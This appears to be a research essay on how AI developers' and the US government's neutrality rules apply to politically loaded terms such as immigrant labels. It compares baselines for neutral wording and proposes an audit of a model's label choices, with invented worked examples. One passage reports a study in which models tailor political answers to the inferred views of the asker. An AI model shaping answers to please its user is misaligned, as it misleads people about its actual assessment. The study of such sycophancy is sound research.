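Even if a model always wrote "undocumented immigrant", someone would still have to decide whether that term was neutral. Developers and the US government have published rules that require neutral or objective answers, and a few of these rules mention wording. Developers apply them in post-training and system prompts, so the rules bear on the fourth link from drift to default wording. Applying them to a particular term requires a neutrality baseline, but they give little guidance on whose usage to take as the baseline, or from which period.

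### Anthropic's preference for neutral terms

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) contains the most direct instruction, which is that Claude should "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". Anthropic put this in the system prompt for its own website, and it also trains Claude to give answers that fit a list of character traits. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's API may set different rules.

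Anthropic does not list neutral terms, say which period's usage determines whether a term is neutral, or explain how to recognize a loaded term. The words "where possible" allow for cases in which no neutral term exists, but Anthropic does not say what Claude should write then.

One of the character traits comes closer to a test. Claude should answer in such a way that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Gentzkow and colleagues' imaginary observer, who hears one phrase and guesses the speaker's party, could apply this test to single terms. A term would pass if the observer still gave each party a probability of 0.5. Using the counts from Congress in 2005, and assuming that both parties spoke equally often,

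P(Republican | "death tax") = 365 / (365 + 35) ≈ 0.91

P(Republican | "estate tax") = 46 / (46 + 195) ≈ 0.19

"Estate tax" is closer to 0.5, but an observer who heard it would still be 81% confident that the speaker was a Democrat. Neither term passes the test, even though the tax code uses "estate tax". The test must also specify a date, because the party associated with a phrase such as "minimum wage" can change.

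Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusing. On equal help, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The evaluation does not score terminology separately, so, as in Phan and colleagues' test, a label that a model used in both answers would probably not lower its score. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on current American politics and did not anticipate future changes in political debate.

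### OpenAI's rule against subjective terms

When an objective stance is appropriate, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Users and developers can override this default. OpenAI does not define "subjective", so its examples are the best guide to the word's meaning.

In one example, a user asks about the jirga, an Afghan institution. The approved answer calls it "a traditional council of elders", while the rejected answer calls it "a tribal council" and adds that modern courts should probably replace it. OpenAI calls the rejected answer judgmental but does not say whether the word "tribal" is part of the reason. In another example, the approved answer refers to the "protests and massacre" in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and gives "June Fourth Incident" as a second name. "Massacre" conveys a judgment, so a strict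 reading of the rule would exclude it. OpenAI seems to accept a judgmental word if it accurately describes what happened.

OpenAI does name a baseline for viewpoints, which is that models should give each view attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". If this rule were applied to terms, acceptance would favour the label that most people use, though OpenAI does not specify which people or when. Evidence would help only where the labels differ in literal meaning. OpenAI has revised the document twice since October 2025, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which may affect terms that imply a claim, such as "unprovoked" in a question about a war.

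OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes
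- amplifying the political stance in the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the political ones.

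None of OpenAI's five categories directly covers which label a model chooses when the user hasn't supplied one. Two of them concern the user's words. A model asked about "illegal aliens" should not put the phrase in scare quotes or reply in harsher terms, but it could repeat or replace the phrase without clearly breaking either rule. OpenAI also had to decide which questions were neutral before testing. It classed "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" as only slightly conservative, though many Democrats would deny that the border was open.

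OpenAI has since built a broader set of tests for how well its models follow the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced the tests in March 2026.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* promises balanced coverage of several viewpoints on divisive topics but has no rule for choosing terms. It also says that Gemini should add no value judgements when a user asks for a summary of an uploaded article. This is hard to apply to a 1995 article about "illegal aliens", because readers today could see a judgement in the phrase if Gemini keeps it, but replacing it would change the source's wording.

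Meta reports that its model Muse Spark is "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias", which describes a test result rather than a rule about wording. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions safeguards to improve "political objectivity". The table of contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists tests of honesty and flattery but none of political bias.

In July 2025, xAI used Grok's system prompt to tell it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Fortune, 2025), which would rule out newsroom usage as a baseline. The company changed the instructions again on 11 July and restored an earlier version on 15 July. The Decoder, citing a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" on 8 July and called that idea "subjective fluff" on 11 July. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much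 more neutral answers. A chatbot's language can therefore change within days without any change in public usage or the model's training.

### "Neutral, nonpartisan tools" for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director known as M-26-04, explains how agencies must apply the order and restates its two principles. First, language models that agencies buy must be truthful and prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Second, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can easily find out about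 them.

The word "intentionally" in the second principle affects how it applies to default labels. If a model uses an outdated label only because its training text contains more old documents than new ones, nobody intended that result. A developer who trains a model to use a particular label does intend it, and may have to tell users. The principle could therefore be stricter on developers who choose terms deliberately than on those who leave the choice to the training data.

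In the memorandum, Vought does not define "partisan" or name a source of neutral terms. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests with paired prompts. These items do not include the training cutoff or the dates of the training text, although a model's documentation may give the cutoff. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

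The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause for the department's AI contracts. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must "not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This requirement applies whatever the developer intended. The clause also bans partisan framing in answers to general questions, but only if it is intentional. A label that a model learned from old text could therefore violate the first requirement without violating the second.

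The Department of Energy can specify the prompts for bias tests, withhold payment and end a contract. Contractors must check every year that the model still complies, and on request they must describe how they monitor it for "bias, drift, or degradation in accuracy". "Drift" presumably means a change in the model's behaviour. A label can also become partisan while the model stays the same, and the yearly check would detect this only if someone had updated the prompts and grading standard.

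Neither the memorandum nor the clause settles which label to use for immigrants. If a model writing for ICE used "illegal alien", it would match the agency's current vocabulary but also use a term associated with Republicans. "Undocumented immigrant" might please Democrats but would depart from ICE's terminology.

### Seven possible baselines

Anyone who applies these rules has to choose a baseline, and the choice can determine the label. Here is what seven baselines would imply for immigrants without legal status:

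| Baseline | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Most common current usage | A phrase with "illegal", judging by American news from 2007 to 2011 |
| Average of the training text | Whichever label occurs most often, from any year |
| Official names | "Undocumented noncitizen" at ICE from 2021, "illegal alien" from 2025 |
| Newsroom style guides | "Illegal immigrant" at the Associated Press until 2013, then a description of how someone entered |
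| The group's own choice | Depends on which immigrants one asks |
| Usage before a term became partisan | "Undocumented aliens" (Carter, 1977) or "illegal aliens" (Clinton, 1995) |
| Terms both sides accept | Possibly "unauthorized immigrant", but no known survey has tested it |

The advantage of using the most common current term is that readers understand it and are unlikely to wonder why the writer chose it. But a term may be common only because one side talks about the subject more, so counting how often it is used doesn't show whether it is an ordinary name or a slogan that caught on.

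A developer who uses the average of the training text avoids making a decision. However, nobody assembled that text as a fair sample of speakers, and duplicated articles can skew it, as can one side writing more than the other. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, objects to the text on political grounds. According to TechCentral, he blamed Grok's "woke" answers on its training on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense". TechCentral replies that data, such as research on climate change, does not depend on the culture wars. That is a good reply about facts, but climate research cannot settle whether "climate change" or "climate crisis" is the neutral term.

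Official names are public and dated, so anyone can check them. They work best as neutral wording when a government is only keeping records and worst when it is a party to the dispute, as with "special military operation", Russia's official name for its invasion of Ukraine.

Editors who write style guides give reasons for their choices, revise them regularly and usually write for readers of more than one party. Poynter (2025) reports that the Associated Press's guide has an estimated 45.5 million users a month in 100 countries. That reach is also a weakness, because one decision can change the wording of hundreds of newspapers, as it did in 2013. Readers who distrust the news media are also unlikely to accept its editors' judgment of which words are neutral.

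There is a strong case for treating the names that groups choose for themselves as neutral, since the people named have the most at stake. "African American", for example, was the ordinary term in the Chicago Defender, even though Democrats in Congress used it more than Republicans did. This approach fails when the name is itself an argument. Opponents of abortion call themselves "pro-life" and supporters of abortion rights call themselves "pro-choice", and each name implies something unflattering about the other side.

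Returning to the wording used before a term became partisan would undo the effect of recent political campaigns. But there may be several earlier terms to choose from, as with those Carter and Clinton used, or no period of agreement to return to, as with "democracy" in the British Parliament of the Thatcher years. Even a term that was once polite, such as "Negro", may be unusable now.

Terms that both sides accept come closest to what most people probably mean by neutral wording, but it is hard to find out whether such a term exists.

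### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes surveying people on each side of an issue about whether an answer fairly includes their view. He defines the neutral answer as the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. He calls this "maximum equal approval" and describes it as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's policy of writing from a "neutral point of view".

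Stray rejects the simpler definition that a neutral model has no effect on anyone's opinions. A model trained to meet it might hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. The definition would not work for labels either. Djourelova and others measured the effect of one label compared with another, so no label is known to have an effect of zero.

Stray's definition is for whole answers, and applying it to single terms raises a problem. He wants approval to be as high as possible and also equal on each side. With only a few labels to choose from, these aims can conflict, as these invented survey results show:

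| Label | Republicans who accept it | Democrats who accept it | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal alien | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| illegal immigrant | 85% | 35% | 35% |
| undocumented immigrant | 30% | 85% | 30% |
| unauthorized immigrant | 55% | 62% | 55% |
| irregular migrant | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Only "irregular migrant" has equal approval, and 80% of each party rejects it. A better rule for labels is to choose the one whose lower approval is highest:

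k* = argmaxₖ min(A_R(k), A_D(k))

A_R(k) and A_D(k) are the shares of Republicans and Democrats who accept label k. This rule selects "unauthorized immigrant", which a majority of each party accepts.

There may be no label that most people on each side accept. If only 40% of Republicans accepted "unauthorized immigrant", it would still beat the other labels, but most Republicans would object to it. Adding a missing argument to a full answer can often win over one side, but a label has no room for additions. A model could instead describe the facts ("people who entered illegally or overstayed a visa"), or mention each side's term once and explain who uses it, though both options take more words.

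Approval does not guarantee accuracy either. Both parties might accept "undocumented" for a group that includes people with work permits, so a developer should check that a label describes the group accurately before asking whether people approve of it. Someone also has to decide whose approval counts. Immigrants without legal status are not one of the two parties, and older and younger members of the same party may disagree.

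Even so, equal approval is the most useful of the seven baselines for choosing a label. A survey has a date and a defined group of respondents, so other researchers can repeat it and see whether a term has lost support. Stray presents equal approval as a default for when nobody has more specific knowledge.

### The Gulf of Mexico and Denali

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and to call Denali, the Alaskan mountain, "Mount McKinley", its federal name until 2015. In each case, both names refer to the same place, so the dispute was only about connotation and who has the authority to choose a name.

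By 10 February the US Geological Survey had changed the gulf's name in its database of place names, but the change was incomplete. FlowingData (2025) noticed that a search on the agency's website gave the new name as the main result, with a link underneath to "Research in the Gulf of Mexico".

Google Maps follows the federal database for users in the United States, so it showed them "Gulf of America". People in Mexico saw "Gulf of Mexico", and people elsewhere saw both names. Apple Maps still used "Gulf of Mexico" on the evening of 10 February, according to FlowingData. A chatbot could copy Google's rule for place names, which depends only on the user's location. If it also showed each user their own side's partisan labels, it might satisfy them individually, but Republicans and Democrats would get different descriptions of the same people.

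The Associated Press kept "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging the new name, because the existing name had been used for more than 400 years and the agency has readers around the world. It adopted "Mount McKinley" because the mountain is entirely within the United States and the president had the authority to rename it. By this reasoning, an official name is decisive only where a single government is in charge. Even there, officials can disagree. Alaska's state government has called the mountain Denali since 1975.

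The White House then barred Associated Press reporters from two events. Poynter reports that the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it was "a fact" that the water off Louisiana was called the Gulf of America, while the agency's executive editor, Julie Pace, said the ban violated the First Amendment. The agency had not changed its usage, but within a month of the order, "Gulf of Mexico," a name nearly everyone had used without thinking, could look like a political statement.

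Usage from before the dispute is a good baseline for the gulf, which had one established name that offended few people, but a poor one for the mountain, whose federal name had already changed in 2015.

A model with a training cutoff in 2024 would probably write "Gulf of Mexico", which matches the Associated Press's decision, and "Denali", which contradicts it. Both names would reflect training text that ended before the 2025 order, not anyone's rule. A model with an even earlier cutoff, such as the 2012 version of TiMaGPT, would probably write "Mount McKinley" and so agree with the order by accident.

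A model with a later training cutoff would not necessarily use the new names. xAI gives January 2026 as the pretraining cutoff for Grok 4.6, a year after the order, but the text available by then included centuries of references to the Gulf of Mexico.

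## How to audit the period behind a model's neutral wording

Nobody seems to have published an audit that dates a model's political vocabulary, but researchers have already tried most of the steps that one would need. A proposed design that combines them runs as follows:

1. Choose sets of rival labels by a rule fixed in advance.
2. Count each label's share of uses by year and type of source.
3. Get the model to write about each subject using prompts that contain none of the labels.
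4. Find the year and source whose shares are closest to the model's.
5. Compare the base model with the chat model.
6. Ask readers from both parties to rate the labels.
7. Repeat the audit at each release.

The closest precedent for this kind of audit is a study of regional English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants. They counted the variants in six pretraining collections and 21 post-training datasets, measured the probabilities ten open models assigned to them, and checked which variety models wrote when prompted only for English. American English was ahead at every stage. For example, it made up 76% of the variants in the post-training data, and 79% of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions read as American. The share of American answers was still 45% when the prompt specified British English.

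Nayeem and Rafiei classified the answers by comparing them with American and British books from 1950 to 2022. Using only books from 2000 onwards changed the accuracy of their method by less than half a percentage point, because regional differences are fairly stable. Political labels can become associated with the other side within a few years, so auditing them requires a separate count for each year.

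### Choosing and counting the labels

An auditor who picks the terms after seeing a model's replies can get almost any result. In *Bridging Dictionary*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2024) used a rule instead. They took 4.7 million tweets from each party's supporters during the 2020 election and selected 796 terms that both sides used often but with significantly different frequency or sentiment. However, an editor set the thresholds for "often" and "significantly" by hand. Auditors should publish their thresholds before anyone tests a model.

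The rule would exclude a label that one party has almost abandoned, so the frequency requirement should apply to each set of rival labels as a whole, not to each label. Tweets from a single year show only that year's disputes, so the rule should also be applied to several periods. Keeping any term that qualifies in at least one period would also find labels that used to divide the parties. People then have to check that the labels in each set refer to the same thing, as Jakob and colleagues' annotators did for rival German terms.

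The next step is to calculate each label's share:

h(k | t, s) = n(k, t, s) / Σⱼ n(j, t, s)

Here n(k, t, s) is the number of times label k appears in year t in source type s, such as left-leaning newspapers or government documents, and the sum covers every label in the set. The year should be when the text was written, not when a crawler copied it. Quotations need a separate count, because a reporter who quotes a senator saying "illegal aliens" did not choose the term. For reprints, an audit could report two counts. Counting an agency story once shows how many writers chose a label, while counting every copy comes closer to what a model learns from.

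### Getting the model to choose a label

Nayeem and Rafiei removed every question that contained one of their variants, so that the prompt would not suggest an answer. This is harder with immigration, because the prompt has to identify the group. "People without papers" hints at "undocumented", "people who broke immigration law" hints at "illegal", and even "people who crossed the border without permission" is close to "unauthorized". No description is perfect, but using several would show how much the result depends on any one.

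A prompt can also be slanted without contested terms. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that opposing assumptions in a question moved the answers of seven open-weight models by 1.22 points on a five-point scale, more than contested terms did.

An audit should begin with ordinary writing tasks and treat a request for neutral wording as a separate condition, because asking a model for the correct or neutral term would not reveal its default wording. *Do language models practice what they preach?*, a 2024 study of gendered language, compared traditional wording with reformed wording such as singular "they". It found that when prompts asked for correct or otherwise good language, the models' choices were closer to those they made under conservative prompts than under progressive ones.

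Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models questions from three political questionnaires. On 500 of the most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans in 70–77% of cases. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to 14–43%. An equivalent opening from a progressive Democrat raised it to only 85–93%, partly because the starting figure was already high.

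When the prompt did not introduce the person asking, the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study usually described that person as a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear. The study measured opinions, so the results may differ for labels. But an auditor who never varies the apparent asker could mistake a model's guess about its user for its default wording.

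Results also depend on the kind of task. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. An audit of labels should include several kinds of writing, such as a news report, a school textbook passage and a letter to a politician.

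The auditor should also record how often a model uses none of the labels. If it avoids them in 80% of its replies, the labels' shares describe only the other 20%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor has counted three labels for immigrants in news articles from three years and measured how often two versions of a model choose each one:

| | "Illegal" | "Undocumented" | "Unauthorized" |
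|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2005 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| News, 2015 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| News, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Base model | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Chat model | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

To compare a model's shares p with a year's shares q, the auditor can use the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

This is the smallest fraction of uses that would have to switch labels to turn one set of shares into the other. For the base model and 2015, it is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05. The full results are:

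| | 2005 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chat model | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The nearest year is a useful description of the base model's wording, but it doesn't show when the training text was written. The model is closest to 2015, yet a mixture of two-thirds 2015 news and one-third 2024 news would have exactly the same shares. A mixture of one-quarter 2005 news and three-quarters 2024 news would come within about 0.01 of the model's shares, closer than 2015 itself.

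The chat model is closest to 2024, but the match is poor, with a total variation distance of 0.30. No mixture of the three years would match better. "Illegal" has a share of at least 0.35 in every year, and so in every mixture, but only 0.05 in the chat model. The total variation distance is at least as large as the gap for any single label, so it must be at least 0.30 for every mixture. The base model has no such gap, so post-training is the more likely cause.

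The base model uses "illegal" three times as often as "unauthorized", while the chat model uses "unauthorized" six times as often as "illegal". Post-training often reduces variety by making a model favour its most common answer more strongly, but that alone would not reverse the order of the labels. An auditor would have to measure the loss of variety for each model, because *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that the same post-training method had different effects depending on the data.

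The auditor should also check sources other than news. Demographers prefer "unauthorized", so the chat model could be imitating research reports. If the chat model wrote explanations while the base model continued news stories, the different tasks might account for some of the difference in wording.

The base model's result also depends on a fairly small difference. If the share of "unauthorized" stayed at 0.15 and the share of "illegal" fell below 0.425, the nearest year would change from 2015 to 2024. For a margin of error of 0.025, the auditor would need

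n ≈ 1.96² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.025² ≈ 1,520

independent replies that use a label. With a base model, the auditor can read the probabilities directly, but needs enough different prompts. The news counts vary by chance too. Splitting one year's articles at random and measuring the distance between the halves would give a noise floor, like the one that researchers use for word embeddings.

### Why the nearest year can mislead

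One party's usage in an earlier year may look like everyone's usage in a later one. Suppose that left- and right-leaning newspapers each supplied half of the labels in the 2015 news:

| | "Illegal" | "Undocumented" | "Unauthorized" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news, 2015 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Right-leaning news, 2015 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| All news, 2015 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| All news, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

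The news of 2024 and the left-leaning news of 2015 use the terms in identical shares, so a model that matched one would match the other equally well. The model might be up to date, or it might have learned one side's vocabulary from nine years earlier. More prompts about immigration could not distinguish these two possibilities.

Other labels might. The auditor can average the distance over K sets of labels and look for the year and source with the lowest result:

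D(t, s) = (1/K) Σᵢ TV(pᵢ, hᵢ(t, s))

The most useful sets of terms are those where the two political sides changed their wording at different times. Pairs with no political associations, such as "e-mail" and "email", would help date the model's ordinary vocabulary. If its choices between them matched 2024 usage, its political vocabulary would be more likely to be current too, though a model could still combine recent spelling with one side's older labels.

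A few sets can also determine the average. Suppose nine sets are each 0.10 from 2015 and 0.12 from 2024, while a tenth is 0.60 from 2015 and 0.10 from 2024. The average distance is 0.15 for 2015 and 0.118 for 2024, so 2024 is closer on average even though nine of the ten sets are closer to 2015.

Recalculating the result without each set in turn would show whether it depends heavily on any one set. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political positions in training data with those of models on eight policy issues, leaving out one issue at a time to estimate how uncertain each correlation was. The standard error was 0.02 to 0.08 for most pairs of model and dataset, but 0.28 for one model, Pythia. An audit of labels should leave out whole topics as well as single sets, because one decision, such as the Associated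 Press's ban, can affect several related labels.

Equal shares can also hide a change in connotation. Suppose two parties write the same amount, and each uses "illegal immigrant" 40% of the time in one year. In a later year, one party uses it 70% of the time and the other 10%. The overall share is still 40%, so the distance between the years is zero, even though the term has become a strong partisan marker. Counts by party would detect this change, but finding out whether a label has become more insulting to everyone requires readers' ratings.

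### Comparing the base and chat models

The base and chat versions of a model need the same task. Juzek and Ward had both versions continue the same half-finished abstracts, which also let them compare the results with what the original authors wrote. The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did. An auditor could cut off news articles just before a political label and compare each model's choice of label with the journalist's. This test should be separate from the test of default wording, because a passage from 2005 may prompt a model to write as people did in 2005.

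Chat models sometimes add remarks such as "Certainly, here is" to a continuation. Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to remove them. This would be risky in an audit of labels, because the cleaning model might also change the label.

Base models can assign a probability to a label directly, but labels differ in length. The auditor should multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each label, then divide by the total for all the labels in the set. An average per token would favor long labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. Nayeem and Rafiei compared averages per token, but only for pairs of sentences with equal numbers of tokens. They found that British variants were less probable in all ten models and that the gap was larger after post-training in each of the five model families, but they caution that it would take a controlled experiment to show that post-training caused the increase.

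Counting labels in the post-training data would provide further evidence, but skewed data is not enough to identify the cause. Ceron and colleagues classified about 6.0% of a pretraining sample for the open model OLMo 3 as politically left- or right-leaning, compared with 2.6% of its supervised fine-tuning data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the pretraining sample and 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data. Yet the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on the policy issues, though less consistently. A label might also be dominant before fine-tuning, although policy positions are not labels.

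Outside auditors usually cannot make this comparison for commercial models, because the companies do not release the base versions. They could test an open model instead, but the result would not necessarily apply to GPT-6 or Claude. They can at least isolate the effect of a published system prompt by running the model with and without it. A developer could run the full comparison and publish the label shares without releasing the base model.

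### Ratings from readers of both parties

*Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (2023) describes a suitable method, in which 476 Americans rated political words from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers were concerned that people rate their own side's words as closer to neutral, so they randomly discarded some of the liberals' ratings because liberals outnumbered conservatives about two to one. An audit should report each side's ratings separately, because an average hides the difference between them.

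Readers should see each label in an otherwise identical sentence and say whether the label would be acceptable in a news report. Estimating acceptance to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 people from each party. In the survey of AI answers that Polarization Research Lab describes, people made about 18 evaluations each. At that rate, the 770 people from both parties could each rate 18 labels. Estimates by age within each party would need a larger sample.

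These ratings can change how to interpret the distances, which measure only how unusual the model's wording is. In the worked example, the chat model uses "unauthorized" twice as often as the news of 2024. If most Republicans and most Democrats accepted that label and rejected the other two, the chat model's departure from the news would be an improvement.

### Language models as graders

Counting labels takes little more than a text search, but judging whether wording is neutral requires a reader. Developers increasingly use language models for this, partly because people would take far longer to grade thousands of answers. In Anthropic's test of political bias, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 16,200 answers.

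Another reason to use a model as the grader is consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, and Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, pairs of people agreed only 85% of the time. A grader that applies the same instructions in the same way is valuable for an audit that runs at every release, as long as the developer keeps that version of the grader available.

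These figures make agreement look stronger than it is, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for the test, acknowledges this and reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. If the 0.55 and the 92% agreement describe the same grades, chance agreement was about 82%, so the graders closed just over half the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Anthropic considers the comparison with people more informative than either number, but it gives no kappa for the people.

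The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. When Anthropic examined the cases, it found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer merely called the issue complex, or in which one side got better evidence and clearer arguments. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Both graders had the same instructions but weighted parts of them differently. The disagreement was useful because it showed that the instructions had left that weighting open.

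Agreement between graders can hide a choice of this kind. For *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) selected three models as graders, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the models' own answers had different political leanings. The graders agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), their average score was 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning answer and −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one. Their average for an answer written to be balanced was 15.5, with little difference between graders, so a balanced model would appear to these graders to lean left.

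That experiment included only one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned left. The scoring system is another possible cause. The graders rated five liberal and five conservative traits, and "nuanced pragmatism" seems to have been one of the liberal ones. If so, an answer would have scored further left simply for being balanced. However, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence of the same problem. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, they found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning.

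Adding graders helps less than one might expect, because they make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. The standard formula for correlated votes gives the equivalent number of independent graders:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested models from seven families on understanding sentences, with 100 human judgements per item as the standard, and found that nine graders were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. Both studies used tasks with answers that researchers could check. Whether a label is neutral has no such answer, so shared errors would be harder to notice.

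A grader may also favour models that resemble it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a grader's scores and the tested model's similarity to it. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

An audit of wording can become circular if the model used as a grader treats its own usage as neutral, because the audit then measures one model's default wording against another's. Suppose the grader would choose "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized" with shares of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Its distance would be 0.05 from the chat model in the worked example and 0.25 from the 2024 news, so it would find almost nothing unusual about the chat model.

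In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object more broadly to "ambiguity collapse", in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the debate by which people would normally choose. One of their examples is OpenAI's test of political bias, whose instructions rely on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". Political traditions interpret these phrases differently, but a grader has to pick one reading to give a score. More detailed instructions help with rival meanings, but borderline cases remain.

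Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between graders can be more worrying than disagreement, because it makes one reading look like the only correct one. "Neutral" can have the same problem, since a grader could judge it by any of several baselines. Audits can still use graders, because every audit has to choose a meaning at some point, but the argument is a reason for people to choose that meaning openly before grading starts.

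One content-moderation system gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the model's verdicts differ. An audit could handle borderline wording the same way. But this would catch only inconsistent grading. It would miss a grader with a firm, outdated idea of neutral wording, because that grader would give the same verdict every time.

Other safeguards address some of these problems. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its grader and tested no other model from Anthropic. It then rescored the answers with another company's model, hid the countries' names and compared the grades with people's. The results stayed much the same. Of these checks, only the comparison with people could reveal a baseline that all the models share, and even that can miss errors if it measures only correlation. In *EuroExec*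 (2026), a grader's scores correlated better with people's than people's did with each other, but the grader rated the best models too high and the worst too low.

An auditor could adapt the idea of hiding names to labels by having the grader score each answer twice, once as written and once with the label replaced by a placeholder. If the grader rated an answer about "illegal immigrants" as less balanced only when the label was visible, the difference in scores would measure the grader's reaction to that word. The auditor could then compare that reaction with those of Republican and Democratic readers. Franzese and colleagues hid words from a model for a similar reason when they looked for new insults.

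Graders are most useful for narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a label is part of a quotation or whether a reply describes the group without naming it. People can check a sample of these decisions against the text. Whether a label counts as neutral should depend on the developer's chosen baseline and on ratings from both parties.

### What a developer could publish

Developers could disclose the basis for their models' wording in a short statement. The entries here are invented:

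| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The label whose acceptance is highest in the party that accepts it less, provided that most people in both parties accept it; otherwise a factual description |
| Date | Reader survey from March 2026; news counts up to December 2025 |
| Term list | 40 sets of rival labels, the rule for selecting them and the preferred label in each |
| Review schedule | At every major release, and within 60 days of a relevant change in law, official terminology or a major style guide |

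A dated term list would let readers see whether a label was chosen deliberately, and object to the choice without guessing the reason for it. The developer should also publish how often its base and chat models use each label, since a model may not follow the list.

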